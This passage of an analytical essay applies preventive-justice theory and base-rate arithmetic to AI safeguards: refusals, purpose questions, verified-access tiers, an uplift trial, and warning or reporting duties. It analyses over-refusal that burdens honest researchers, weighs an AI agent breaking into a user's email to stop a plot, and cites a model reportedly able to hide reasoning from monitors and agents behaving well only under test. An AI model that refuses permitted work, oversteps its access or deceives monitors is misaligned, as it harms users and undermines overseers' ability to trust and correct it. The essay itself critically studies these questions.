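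Suppose 10 people in a country of 1,000,000 are plotting a mass killing. A screening test that catches 90 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 9 plotters and about 10,000 people who are not plotting anything.

- True positives: 90 per cent of 10 is 9.
- False positives: 1 per cent of the other 999,990 is about 10,000.
- Chance that a flagged person is a plotter: 9 out of about 10,009, or roughly one in 1,100.

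The result depends mostly on how rare plotters are. Catching every plotter would add only one true positive. For half the people flagged to be plotters, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 111,000.

Further tests help if their mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A second test with the same accuracy, applied to everyone flagged, would leave about 8 plotters and 100 innocent people. A third would leave about 7 plotters and one innocent person, but by then the tests would have missed three of the original ten plotters. In practice the mistakes are rarely unrelated. If the first test flags a teenager because he writes about school shootings, the second assessor will probably worry about the same writing.

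A test produces a smaller share of false alarms when it is used on people who have already come to notice for a good reason. Among 1,000 people with records of violence, 300 might be violent again. A mediocre test that correctly classifies 70 per cent of each group would flag 210 of those 300, and also 210 of the other 700. Half of the people flagged would be violent again, which is far better than one in 1,100 but still a poor basis for locking somebody up.

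How the state treats the people it flags therefore matters a great deal. Talking politely to ten thousand people to find nine killers might be worthwhile, though it would take a lot of police officers, but detaining all ten thousand would be monstrous.

### What studies of violence prediction find

Researchers can seldom test a prediction of danger, because the state usually locks up the person it fears. They had a chance after a 1966 Supreme Court ruling led New York to move 967 patients to ordinary hospitals, which officials had considered them too dangerous for. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for four years and found that only about a fifth assaulted anyone, in hospital or outside. In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan reviewed research on people in institutions who had a mental illness and had been violent before, and concluded that clinicians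 who predicted they would be violent were right at most one time in three.

Structured questionnaires have since improved on unaided judgement, but they still wrongly rate many people as dangerous. Seena Fazel and colleagues (2012), in the *BMJ*, combined 73 samples containing 24,827 people assessed with such instruments. Of those rated at moderate or high risk of violence, 41 per cent went on to be violent. Of those rated at moderate or high risk of sexual offending, 23 per cent went on to commit a sexual offence. The instruments were much better at identifying people who would not be violent, since 91 per cent of those rated low risk committed no violence.

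Fazel's team concluded that these tools should not be the only basis for decisions about detention or release. The figures suggest that the tools are better suited to deciding whom to release. The figures come from groups in which violence was fairly common, so a similar tool would do much worse on the general public. There is even less evidence for terrorism, because there have been too few attackers to show which signs distinguish them from angry people who never attack anyone.

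### Safeguards that prevention escapes

The law professor Carol Steiker gave the critique its usual name in a 1998 article on the limits of the "preventive state". She argued that courts and scholars had neglected prevention, so a government could avoid juries, the criminal standard of proof and the ban on double punishment by calling its actions preventive. *Salerno* and *Hendricks* fit her argument well, since both depended on whether the detention counted as punishment, a distinction that may not matter to the person detained.

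In 2007, Lucia Zedner described a move towards a "pre-crime" society, in which the authorities calculate risks and act on them rather than respond to crimes after they happen, and private firms and ordinary citizens join in. According to the *Book review* of her monograph with Ashworth, the pair analyse nine families of preventive measures, many of which combine civil and criminal enforcement.

For detention, Ashworth and Zedner propose a presumption that each person is harmless. The state could rebut it only by proving a significant risk of serious harm, normally from someone who had already committed a grave violent offence. They also call for regular review by a court, non-punitive conditions and real help for the detainee to become safe. IPP failed most of these requirements, and Minnesota's programme seems to have failed at least the last.

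The government could reply that preventive measures condemn nobody and so do not need rules designed for punishment. Beyleveld and Brownsword take this reply seriously in *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling, Smart Prediction*, asking why the presumption of innocence, or the concern about false positives, should carry over to something more like risk management.

Their answer draws on the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must want the means to it. Some means, such as life and a reasonably settled mind, are necessary for almost any purpose, so each person must claim a right to them. Since this claim rests only on being someone who acts, each person must grant everyone else the same right. If the argument is sound, the state must respect these rights whether it punishes or prevents.

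Beyleveld and Brownsword admit that sceptics doubt the step from needing something to having a right to it, and the step from one person's right to everyone's. Even if both steps hold, a plotter's intended victims have the same rights as the plotter. The argument explains why a wrongly detained man has a serious complaint, but not how much risk others must bear for his sake.

### Citizens and enemies

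In *Democratic limits to preventive criminal law* (2013), Peter Ramsay objects on democratic grounds to offences of preparation and possession and to the offence of breaching a preventive order. He thinks these laws result from taking a liberal principle too far, although people often attribute them to democratic majorities overriding liberal principles. In his other work he identifies the principle as protection for people's sense of security, which makes each citizen responsible for reassuring the rest. He argues that citizens can be truly represented only if they are politically independent of the government, and that these offences undermine that independence.

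One objection is that elected politicians passed these laws and voters mostly like them. Ramsay can answer that a majority may still damage the conditions that make its own vote meaningful. This answer is convincing for an order that controls whom a young person with extreme opinions may talk to and lets the police read his accounts. It is much less convincing for a rule about registering anthrax, which does not affect anyone's politics.

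In a 2004 article, the German theorist Günther Jakobs distinguished criminal law for citizens from criminal law for enemies (*Feindstrafrecht*). In his account, a citizen who commits a crime remains a member of the legal community, and his punishment reaffirms the rule he broke. An enemy has rejected the legal order so thoroughly that nobody can rely on him to obey it, so the state treats him as a source of danger. Jakobs saw signs of enemy law in statutes that punish people as early as the preparation stage, without reducing the sentence to match, and that cut back procedural rights.

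He first used the idea in the 1980s as a warning. He later argued that some enemy law was unavoidable and that the state should keep it separate so that it would not spread into the law for everyone else. Most German scholars rejected this. The state would have to decide who the enemies were before a trial had established what they had done, and the arithmetic above shows how often it would be wrong. Still, the idea is an uncomfortably accurate description of a TPIM based partly on secret evidence.

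### Harcourt on actuarial prediction

In *Against Prediction* (2007), Bernard Harcourt argued against relying on better data to answer many of these complaints. An *actuarial* method estimates a person's risk from the record of people who share his characteristics, as an insurer does with drivers. In a passage that Beyleveld and Brownsword quote, Harcourt calls advances in such methods "exogenous shocks to our legal system". They come from disciplines that do not deal with the purpose of punishment, yet they make theories of punishment based on danger seem natural.

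He also had two practical objections. One is a *ratchet*. Suppose 2 in every 100 people in each of two districts carry an illegal knife. The police search 800 people in the first district and 200 in the second, and find 16 knives and 4. Now 80 per cent of the knife carriers in their records come from the first district, which seems to justify searching there again. The records don't show that people in both districts carry knives at the same rate.

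The other objection is that total crime could rise even if every prediction were accurate. If the people the police watch have few alternatives to crime, extra attention may hardly change what they do, while those the police now ignore may offend more. Harcourt's remedy was to make more searches and audits random.

These objections are strongest where the data come from the police's own choices. They matter less for an outcome that the police can't overlook, such as murder. And they don't show that unaided judgement is better, since an officer's hunch can have the same bias without leaving a record to check.

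### Regulating what happens anyway

Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, replied to critics of the preventive state in *Preemption* (2006). He argued that governments have always acted on predictions, as when they quarantine the sick, deny bail and bind people over to keep the peace. He warned that if scholars refuse to discuss when this is acceptable, officials will go on doing it without rules. He wanted an open body of law on prevention that would state how many mistaken restrictions society will accept to avoid one disaster.

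Christopher Slobogin, another American law professor, had already proposed part of such a law in 2003. Under his proposal, the more severe the restriction, the more certain the state would have to be of the danger. A one in 1,100 chance might then justify looking at someone's public records, but never detaining them.

Dershowitz is right that the practice won't disappear, and a statute at least gives a court something to enforce. Britain's move from detaining foreign suspects to issuing 31 TPIM notices in 11 years supports his view. But Parliament debated IPP openly and judges imposed it in public, and it still caught nearly ten times as many people as officials had expected. Open rules seem to restrain a government only if they are strict and somebody has a reason to count the mistakes.

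Paul Robinson, who ran the locksmith experiments with Darley, argued in a 2001 *Harvard Law Review* article that American legislatures were disguising preventive detention as punishment. His main example was the "three strikes" laws that impose very long sentences for a third felony. The third crime may be minor, he argued, so what the offender deserves can't explain the sentence, and the real aim is to keep a dangerous person locked up.

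Robinson thought that detention disguised as punishment was both unjust and bad at preventing crime. On the day of sentencing, a judge has to predict how dangerous someone will be decades later. The judge relies on a criminal record, which only grows with age, while most people become less violent as they get older. The state ends up holding harmless old men and releasing dangerous young ones with short records. Robinson proposed that courts punish people only as they deserve, and then openly decide whether to keep a few in civil detention. The state would have to justify the detention again at regular intervals and make its conditions no harsher than safety required.

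His diagnosis is convincing, and it describes IPP almost exactly. His remedy, though, depends on the reviews being real. Minnesota labelled its detention honestly and held people in a separate institution, yet for two decades it released hardly anyone. Robinson could answer that a state which admits it is detaining people because they are dangerous can at least be asked why none of them ever stops being dangerous, whereas a judge who has imposed 25 years for a third felony never has to reconsider the prisoner's case.

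## What an AI could do by refusing help and limiting access

Nearly all legal tools for preventing crime ultimately depend on force. A court can convict the office worker or order him to stay away from his colleague, but he could ignore the court if nobody could arrest him. An AI system can't arrest anyone, but it can use *non-forcible measures* to do some of what the law does. These measures prevent harm without confining anyone, seizing or threatening people or their property, or breaking into property or computer systems.

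| Legal tool | The part that needs force or state authority | What an AI system could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Arrest, trial and punishment | Stop helping once a request shows that a crime is under way |
| Conspiracy and solicitation | Arrest, trial and punishment | Decline to join in the plan |
| Encouraging or assisting crime; material support | Punishing the helper | Refuse the help |
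| Undercover operations | Arresting the suspect after deceiving him | Nothing, since tempting users into crime would itself encourage crime |
| Possession offences | Searching people and homes, seizing things, punishment | Refuse to produce the forbidden thing, such as a bomb manual |
| Peaceful-purpose test for biological agents | Seizure, and up to ten years in prison | Ask what the help is for, and judge whether the type and quantity fit the answer |
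| Licences and registration | Inspecting premises and punishing people who don't register | Check who users are before giving them risky capabilities |
| Bans on restricted persons | Government background checks and punishment | Withhold risky capabilities from users who have misused them |
| Screening of DNA and poison sales | Forcing every seller to take part | Screen requests in the same way |
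| Offences of preparing terrorism or mass killing | Arrest, and up to life in prison | Refuse help with any stage of the plan |
| Binding over and preventive orders | An order from a court or minister, and punishment for breach | Limit what an account can do |
| Detention before trial or after a sentence | Confinement | Nothing |

A model takes some of these measures during a conversation, while its maker decides who may use it. An AI system might also warn somebody or tell the authorities, which likewise requires no force but affects people's privacy much more.

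### Why force is ruled out

Suppose the office worker tells an AI agent that he is making a toxin, and the agent can break into his email and cancel his order for materials. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly get into a computer system without authority. The police can do so under legal powers, but wanting to prevent a murder is not a general defence for anyone else. American federal law is similar. The agent could not be guilty, but a company or user who set it to do this could be.

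Police must also usually justify such an intrusion to a magistrate or judge first. An AI agent that broke in on its own judgement would skip that check, and because plotters are rare, most of the people whose email it entered would probably be innocent.

A woman who sees her colleague holding a dangerous cup doesn't need permission to knock it away, but an AI can seldom tell from a conversation that an attack is certain or imminent.

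### Refusal

If someone asks a chatbot to help him make a toxin, it can refuse. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a shopkeeper must refuse to sell rat poison to a customer he believes will use it for murder, but he may also refuse on a much weaker suspicion, without evidence. If he is wrong, the customer loses a purchase but doesn't get a criminal record. A refusal therefore doesn't raise Simester and von Hirsch's main worry about early offences, that the state will falsely condemn someone.

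Suppose 100,000 people a month ask a chatbot how to make a certain poison, and five of them mean to use it. If the chatbot refuses them all and each refusal wastes ten minutes, the other 99,995 lose about 16,700 hours in total, or just under two years of one person's life. That loss is reasonable if it prevents even one murder a month, but nobody could justify convicting 99,995 harmless people to catch five.

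The calculation assumes that a refusal does little harm and that refusals prevent murders. The first assumption is false for a doctor with a poisoned patient. She is more like the man in Tadros's example who needs a bed on a freezing night, although a chatbot can usually explain how to treat a poisoning without explaining how to make the poison. The second assumption is much harder to establish.

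### AI agents that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should make AI agents refuse illegal actions, even when the person they work for asks, because these agents could increasingly do things that would be illegal if a human did them. It defines AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Under this proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them the rights of legal persons.

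The proposal matters most for governments. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before giving agents government power, officials should verify that they will obey the law, even when instructed to break it. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government that replaced them with obedient software would lose that protection.

In an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe described a system that treats laws as applying to it just as they would to a human. Such an agent must refuse to help the office worker once it believes he will poison his colleague, because a human helper with that belief would be guilty. It may also have to refuse somebody the police couldn't charge. A boy who plans a school massacre alone and wants to know where the exits are may not have committed any offence yet, but somebody who helped him, believing he would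 go through with it, would already be guilty of assisting murder. The same rule would forbid the agent to break into the boy's computer.

But this standard applies too late to guard against disasters. Under the 2007 Act, suspicion is not enough for liability, so an agent that did only what the law required could help a user it merely suspected of planning an epidemic. Laws also differ between countries, and some are unjust. The article therefore concentrates on core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

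Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal side of the proposal workable, since legal systems such as Spain's already recognise entities that are not full legal persons. She has doubts about the engineering, because an agent might obey the law while its makers are testing it and stop when they watch less closely. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that this model, released in September 2026, can hide its reasoning from internal monitors. That ability makes good behaviour under test weaker evidence of how a model will behave later, even if the model never uses it.

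### Asking what it is for

An AI system can apply the peaceful-purpose test from 18 U.S.C. 175(b) to a request. It can ask what the user is trying to do, then consider whether that purpose requires the organism or toxin in question, and in what quantity. A student writing an essay about how ricin harms cells doesn't need a method for producing it. A laboratory testing a vaccine may need to grow a pathogen, but is unlikely to need factory-scale amounts.

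A chatbot that asks for a reason makes the user justify the request, as the civil procedure for seizing a biological agent makes the holder justify having it. This is fair when a mistake does the user little harm. Answering a question is less trouble than signing the register Mill proposed for buyers of poison.

The test works badly when peaceful and hostile purposes require the same work, as they often do in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. A stated purpose therefore helps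 an AI judge a request mainly when the two don't match.

### Inferring intent from a conversation

A jury can consider what a person did as well as what he said, but a chatbot usually has only what he typed. It can't examine physical evidence or hear from witnesses, and it must decide in seconds.

An AI can look for signs of harmful intent, such as a stated aim ("I want to get rid of my colleague"), questions about details that matter only to someone planning harm, or a story that changes after a refusal. None of these signs is reliable. People type threats in anger that they would never carry out, and a crime novelist may want the same details as a murderer. A jury would hear from the novelist's publisher, but a chatbot can only ask the novelist. Helping a real poisoner is a harder mistake to avoid, because a careful one has every reason not to mention his colleague. If he asks only what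 a curious student would ask, his intention does not appear in the conversation.

Many automated safeguards judge the request without judging the person who made it. Ashton describes a similar approach that English law once took. In *DPP v Smith* (1960), the House of Lords held that a person intends the natural consequences of his actions, whether or not he foresaw them. The law soon abandoned this rule because it blurred the difference between murder and manslaughter. The rule was unjust as a basis for convicting people, but it suits decisions about whether to answer a question, because a system can decide based only on what the answer could lead to, without accusing the user of anything.

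A stated wish to hurt somebody is a good reason for an AI to withhold help that would otherwise be harmless, such as finding a colleague's home address. For information that could help start an epidemic, it is safer to restrict the content whatever the user seems to want, because a single mistake could do so much harm. Like a flat ban on possession, this restriction also affects people with good reasons for wanting the information.

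### One model under two levels of safeguards

When legislators ban something, they usually license exceptions for people who have a good reason. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI similarly restricted their models' biology and hacking capabilities but gave access to approved users with a legitimate need.

Anthropic at first kept its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. In April it was giving about 40 organisations access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while OpenAI was trying to make its own cyber tools more widely available to people who verified their identity. Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, and said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

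In June Anthropic released one model in two forms. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect requests in dangerous areas. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. A small group of approved organisations got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards lifted.

At first, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5. It said the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and give a malicious user significant help. It expected to block many harmless questions, but preferred that to withholding the model from everyone for weeks or months. On 7 August it announced a classifier that flagged biology questions about 85 per cent less often in the company's own tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, but questions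 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

On 1 September the company replaced the pair with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Anyone may use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in software, but requests for an *exploit*, a working method of attacking through a flaw, go to a weaker model. Mythos 5.1 handles those requests for approved users. A later pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, works the same way.

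People who want the permissive version apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program or the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
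| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live photo of themselves. Organisations give their registration details and describe their work. Those seeking the second tier must also show evidence of expertise and confirm that they run background checks on staff. These requirements are close to the American rules on select agents. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do, which partly serves the purpose of an inspection.

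The rules at every tier forbid extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose, even for approved users. Identity checks can't reveal what an approved user intends, as the anthrax letters suggest, but keeping records gives the company some chance of noticing misuse afterwards.

OpenAI's scheme for security work, Daybreak, has two tiers. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks and the intended use before deciding whether to approve an applicant. Even approved users get the standard safeguards until they switch on the permissive setting for a request. That is sensible, since someone with permission for risky work doesn't need it for every request.

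Organisations can use OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to explain who they are and what they propose to do. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind, a separate life-sciences model, to eligible institutions doing legitimate research. These conditions are stricter than the criminal law, and Steve Kurtz, the artist who grew harmless bacteria at home, would probably not have met them.

The state has some role in these private schemes. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company also had to withdraw Mythos 5 for a time because of export controls, and restored it to a set of American organisations after the government approved. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to American organisations. This limit resembles the bar on restricted persons, because it excluded even careful scientists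 if they worked for organisations elsewhere.

### A trial with laboratory novices

If AI gives a would-be attacker little help, refusing to help achieves little. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no experience of such work, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

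The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody received instructions on method. Together, the five tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the assigned virus was a standard laboratory tool not known to cause disease.

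The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI users also got further through the steps of most tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials.

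The failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. So few participants succeeded that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. When they combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

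The trial compared novices using AI without safety classifiers, its main automatic safeguards, with novices using no AI, so the gap between the groups is roughly the most that refusing everything could reduce a novice's success. If the estimate of 1.4 is right, removing AI would cut a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 30 per cent. At the top of the range the cut would be about 62 per cent, and at the bottom the novice would do better without AI.

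The trial can't show that refusals today cut the chance of an epidemic by 30 per cent, though a cut of that size would be well worth having. The participants had a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and they were not trying to hurt anyone. They were novices, and a trained biologist might gain more from AI because she would notice its mistakes. The models were more than a year older than those that Anthropic now restricts, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer ones. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 could give significant help rests on the company's own assessments.

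The trial suggests that manual skill was a bigger obstacle than information for these beginners. For pathogens, then, refusal can add to controls on materials but would be a poor replacement for them. The result is less relevant to poisons, since the office worker doesn't need to build a virus.

### Honest users who get a refusal

These measures mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers at Fable 5's launch, when it emerged that the model would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many people who defend computer systems were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard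 safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

Refusing help can make the world less safe. An engineer who can't check whether a flaw is real may leave it open to attackers, and a delay in developing a vaccine may lead to deaths that nobody will count. In cases like these, ten minutes of lost time is far too low an estimate of the harm a refusal does.

The companies report large improvements, but their figures are hard to interpret. Readers can't tell from a fall of 85 per cent how many honest users still get a weaker answer. Anthropic also says its security safeguards for Fable 5.1 produce 60 per cent fewer false positives, partly because it now permits the search for software flaws. Some of the improvement therefore came from changing the rule rather than from judging users more accurately. The change may well be right, since defenders need to find flaws,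 but it means the number of false positives depends on what the company decides to allow.

Wrongly rerouting a question still does much less harm than a prosecution like Kurtz's. A biologist whom Fable 5.1 turns away gets an answer from a weaker model and can apply for access. An amateur without an institution has the strongest complaint, because there may be no access scheme he can apply to.

### Decisions without appeal

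An applicant whom Anthropic turns down for its security programme may apply again after seven days, but the published rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. By contrast, a person whom the Home Secretary bars from a British laboratory that holds listed pathogens can appeal, and even a terrorism suspect under a TPIM gets a judge's review.

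A company can reply that it is not the state, and that a shop can turn away a customer without a tribunal. This is a good answer when an AI refuses a single question, since the user can rephrase an innocent request or look up the answer elsewhere. It is weaker when a small testing firm has built its business on a model and then loses access, because when a handful of companies hold the best tools, losing access begins to resemble losing a licence.

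People can't challenge a restriction they don't know about. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed to a passage in Anthropic's June announcement about users who might be developing competing AI models. The company said it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness for such work without telling them, unlike its visible limits on biology and hacking, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The public hearing that Ashworth and Zedner want for preventive powers would be absurd for a chatbot's refusals, but telling people that a restriction applies to them takes almost no effort. An independent review for those who lose verified access would take more work, but there would be few enough cases to make it practical.

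### Other models

Someone refused by one AI system can try another, as honest users already do. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. If plotters switch as easily, a cautious company will lose customers without stopping any plots.

How much a refusal achieves depends on what the plotter wants. For anything already in libraries, a refusal by one model achieves very little, and the trial shows how far novices got without any AI. For abilities that only the newest models have, the nearest substitute may be much worse or similarly restricted. OpenAI, for example, blocked the writing of exploits when it launched GPT-6 Astra. This advantage doesn't last. Before the June launch, Anthropic expected that models with hacking skills like Mythos's could become more common within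 six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. Even a short delay is useful, because approved defenders can use the restricted models to repair their systems in the meantime.

There is also an argument for refusing even when it wouldn't prevent the harm. A shopkeeper who believes his customer is a murderer has no defence under the 2007 Act just because the shop next door sells the same poison. If every company relied on that excuse, nobody would refuse. But the argument applies only when the company has reason to believe a particular user means harm. It doesn't justify turning away thousands of honest biologists to keep out one person who can get the same answer elsewhere. Such broad restrictions need evidence that they make a difference, and they are easiest to defend for a few dangerous abilities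 that other models don't yet offer.

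## What an AI could do by warning and reporting

If a chatbot only refuses to help the office worker, he can look for help elsewhere, and neither his colleague nor anyone who could protect her learns that he wants her dead. If the chatbot warned her, or its maker told the police, someone could act on what he had typed. Neither step uses force, but a report may bring armed officers to somebody's door, so a mistaken report can do much more harm than a mistaken refusal.

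### When people must speak up

Most people who learn of a planned crime have no legal duty to tell anyone. England once had an offence of hiding a felony, called *misprision of felony*, but it disappeared when Parliament abolished the category of felonies in 1967. The office worker's friend can hear the whole plan and keep quiet without committing a crime, as long as he doesn't help or encourage him.

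American federal law still has the offence of misprision of felony. Under 18 U.S.C. 4, a person who knows that someone has committed a federal felony is guilty if he "conceals" it and does not tell the authorities as soon as possible. Courts require an act of concealment, such as destroying evidence or lying to investigators, so silence alone is not a crime. The felony must also have happened already, so a plan counts only if making it was itself a felony, as a conspiracy often is.

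The case of Thomas Tholen, a freelance artist in Utah, shows how much the concealment matters. His cousin Roger Bergendorff, who had made ricin in the 1990s, lived in Tholen's house in 2005 and 2006. In February 2008 Bergendorff was hospitalized in Las Vegas with breathing problems. Tholen cleared out his cousin's motel room and alerted the authorities to containers that held about four grams of ricin. But he told Las Vegas police and the FBI that Bergendorff had never mentioned the poison. According to KSL's *Cousin who knew about ricin gets 2 years probation*, Tholen later said he had lied because he was scared, and the prosecutor complained that he had put investigators off "for the better part of a week".

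The Las Vegas Sun reported that the indictment combined the failure to report with a false statement meant to hide the crime. Tholen faced up to three years in prison. He pleaded guilty, and the judge gave him two years' probation and a $500 fine. Bergendorff received three and a half years for the ricin and some unregistered gun silencers, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). If Tholen had kept quiet without lying, he would probably have committed no crime.

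British law is stricter about terrorism. Under section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, a person commits an offence if he has information that he knows or believes might materially help to prevent an act of terrorism, or to catch someone involved in one, and fails without reasonable excuse to disclose it as soon as he reasonably can. The maximum sentence is ten years. In 2008 an English court jailed Yeshi Girma, whose husband had tried to blow up an Underground train in July 2005, partly for failing to warn anyone. The friends who heard Jack Renshaw's plan to kill his MP almost certainly had this duty too. But a mother who finds her son's plan for a school massacre has no duty under section 38B if he has no political or religious cause.

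Therapists in some places have a wider duty. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, who was in Brazil, and Poddar killed her after she came home. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. Justice William Clark dissented because he feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that violence would increase.

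| Rule | Who it covers | What triggers it | Is a report compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 4 | Anyone | Knowledge that somebody has committed a federal felony | In effect only for people who also hide the crime |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 38B | Anyone | Knowledge or belief that information might help prevent terrorism or catch a terrorist | Yes |
| *Tarasoff* | Therapists in California; many other states have a version | A patient who is a serious danger to another person | The therapist must take reasonable steps, which may include a warning or a report |
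| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Companies that store content for users | Suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely | Yes, promptly |
| 18 U.S.C. 2702 | American communication and storage providers | Good-faith belief in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | No, but the provider may disclose messages to the government |

It is uncertain how well the last two rules fit chatbots. Congress passed the original American statute in 1986, with telephones and early email in mind, and the EU adopted the Digital Services Act a month before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page links to reports under the EU Act, so the company seems to accept that the Act covers at least part of its service. If Article 18 applies to private chats, a company must report in Europe when it suspects that a killing is likely, whereas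 American law lets it keep quiet even when it is certain.

Child abuse images are an exception, because American providers must report any they find. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. The image is itself illegal, so nobody has to guess what the user will do next, as they would with a threat.

### Warning the user, a friend or the victim

A model can warn a user within the conversation. It can tell the office worker that he is describing a murder, urge him to stop and give him the number of a crisis line. The warning doesn't reduce his privacy, and if the model has misunderstood him, he loses only a few seconds.

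Sympathetic replies and crisis lines may achieve very little. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) analyses a year of messages from Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 and has pleaded not guilty. He had sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages, some of them lonely, aggrieved or suicidal, and it had replied sympathetically and suggested crisis lines. On the morning of the shooting, it answered 19 questions about guns and mass shootings and told him when the student union was busiest. The attack began about three minutes after his last question. This is only one case, though, and a study of attackers' chats leaves out anyone whom a kind reply stopped.

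Warning Tatiana Tarasoff would have protected her better than telling the campus police did. But a chatbot usually has no way to contact the intended victim, and may know only her first name. If it warned the wrong woman, it would frighten a stranger and accuse someone she might know. Even the right woman might confront the office worker and provoke him.

These problems mostly disappear when the person using the chatbot is the potential victim or a friend of the plotter. Suppose the colleague asks a chatbot why her coffee tastes bitter and mentions that the man at the next desk keeps offering to make it. The chatbot can tell her not to drink it and to keep the cup for the police. If the office worker's friend asks what to do about an alarming conversation, the chatbot can help him report it. A friend exposed Renshaw, and another exposed Jack Sawyer in Vermont, so good advice to such friends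 may be the most useful warning an AI can give.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also allows the company to notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its systems and reviewers see signs of acute distress, but the parents can't read the conversations. The policy promised a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Both measures are better suited to users who may hurt themselves than to users who may hurt others, since a violent user's family may be in danger.

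### Flagging the conversation to the company

Software that finds signs of a planned attack can alert the company's staff without contacting anyone outside. OpenAI uses automated systems to scan for possible threats, and trained reviewers then look at the flagged conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the account or pass it on for closer investigation.

Suppose 1,000 of a billion users are planning to kill somebody, and the software flags 90 per cent of them and one in every 1,000 other users. It would flag 900 plotters and about a million people who are not plotting anything.

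Reviewers can then remove most of the false alarms, but like the chatbot they can see only text. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, thinks a credible threat can be recognised only from a pattern across several sessions. Looking for such patterns requires the company to keep and study more of what each user writes.

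The usual result of a review is a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of all kinds. A ban makes sense for a spammer, but banning a suspected killer without reporting him may be the worst option, because he learns that someone has noticed and moves to another service, and the company can no longer see what he is planning.

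### Models that contact outsiders themselves

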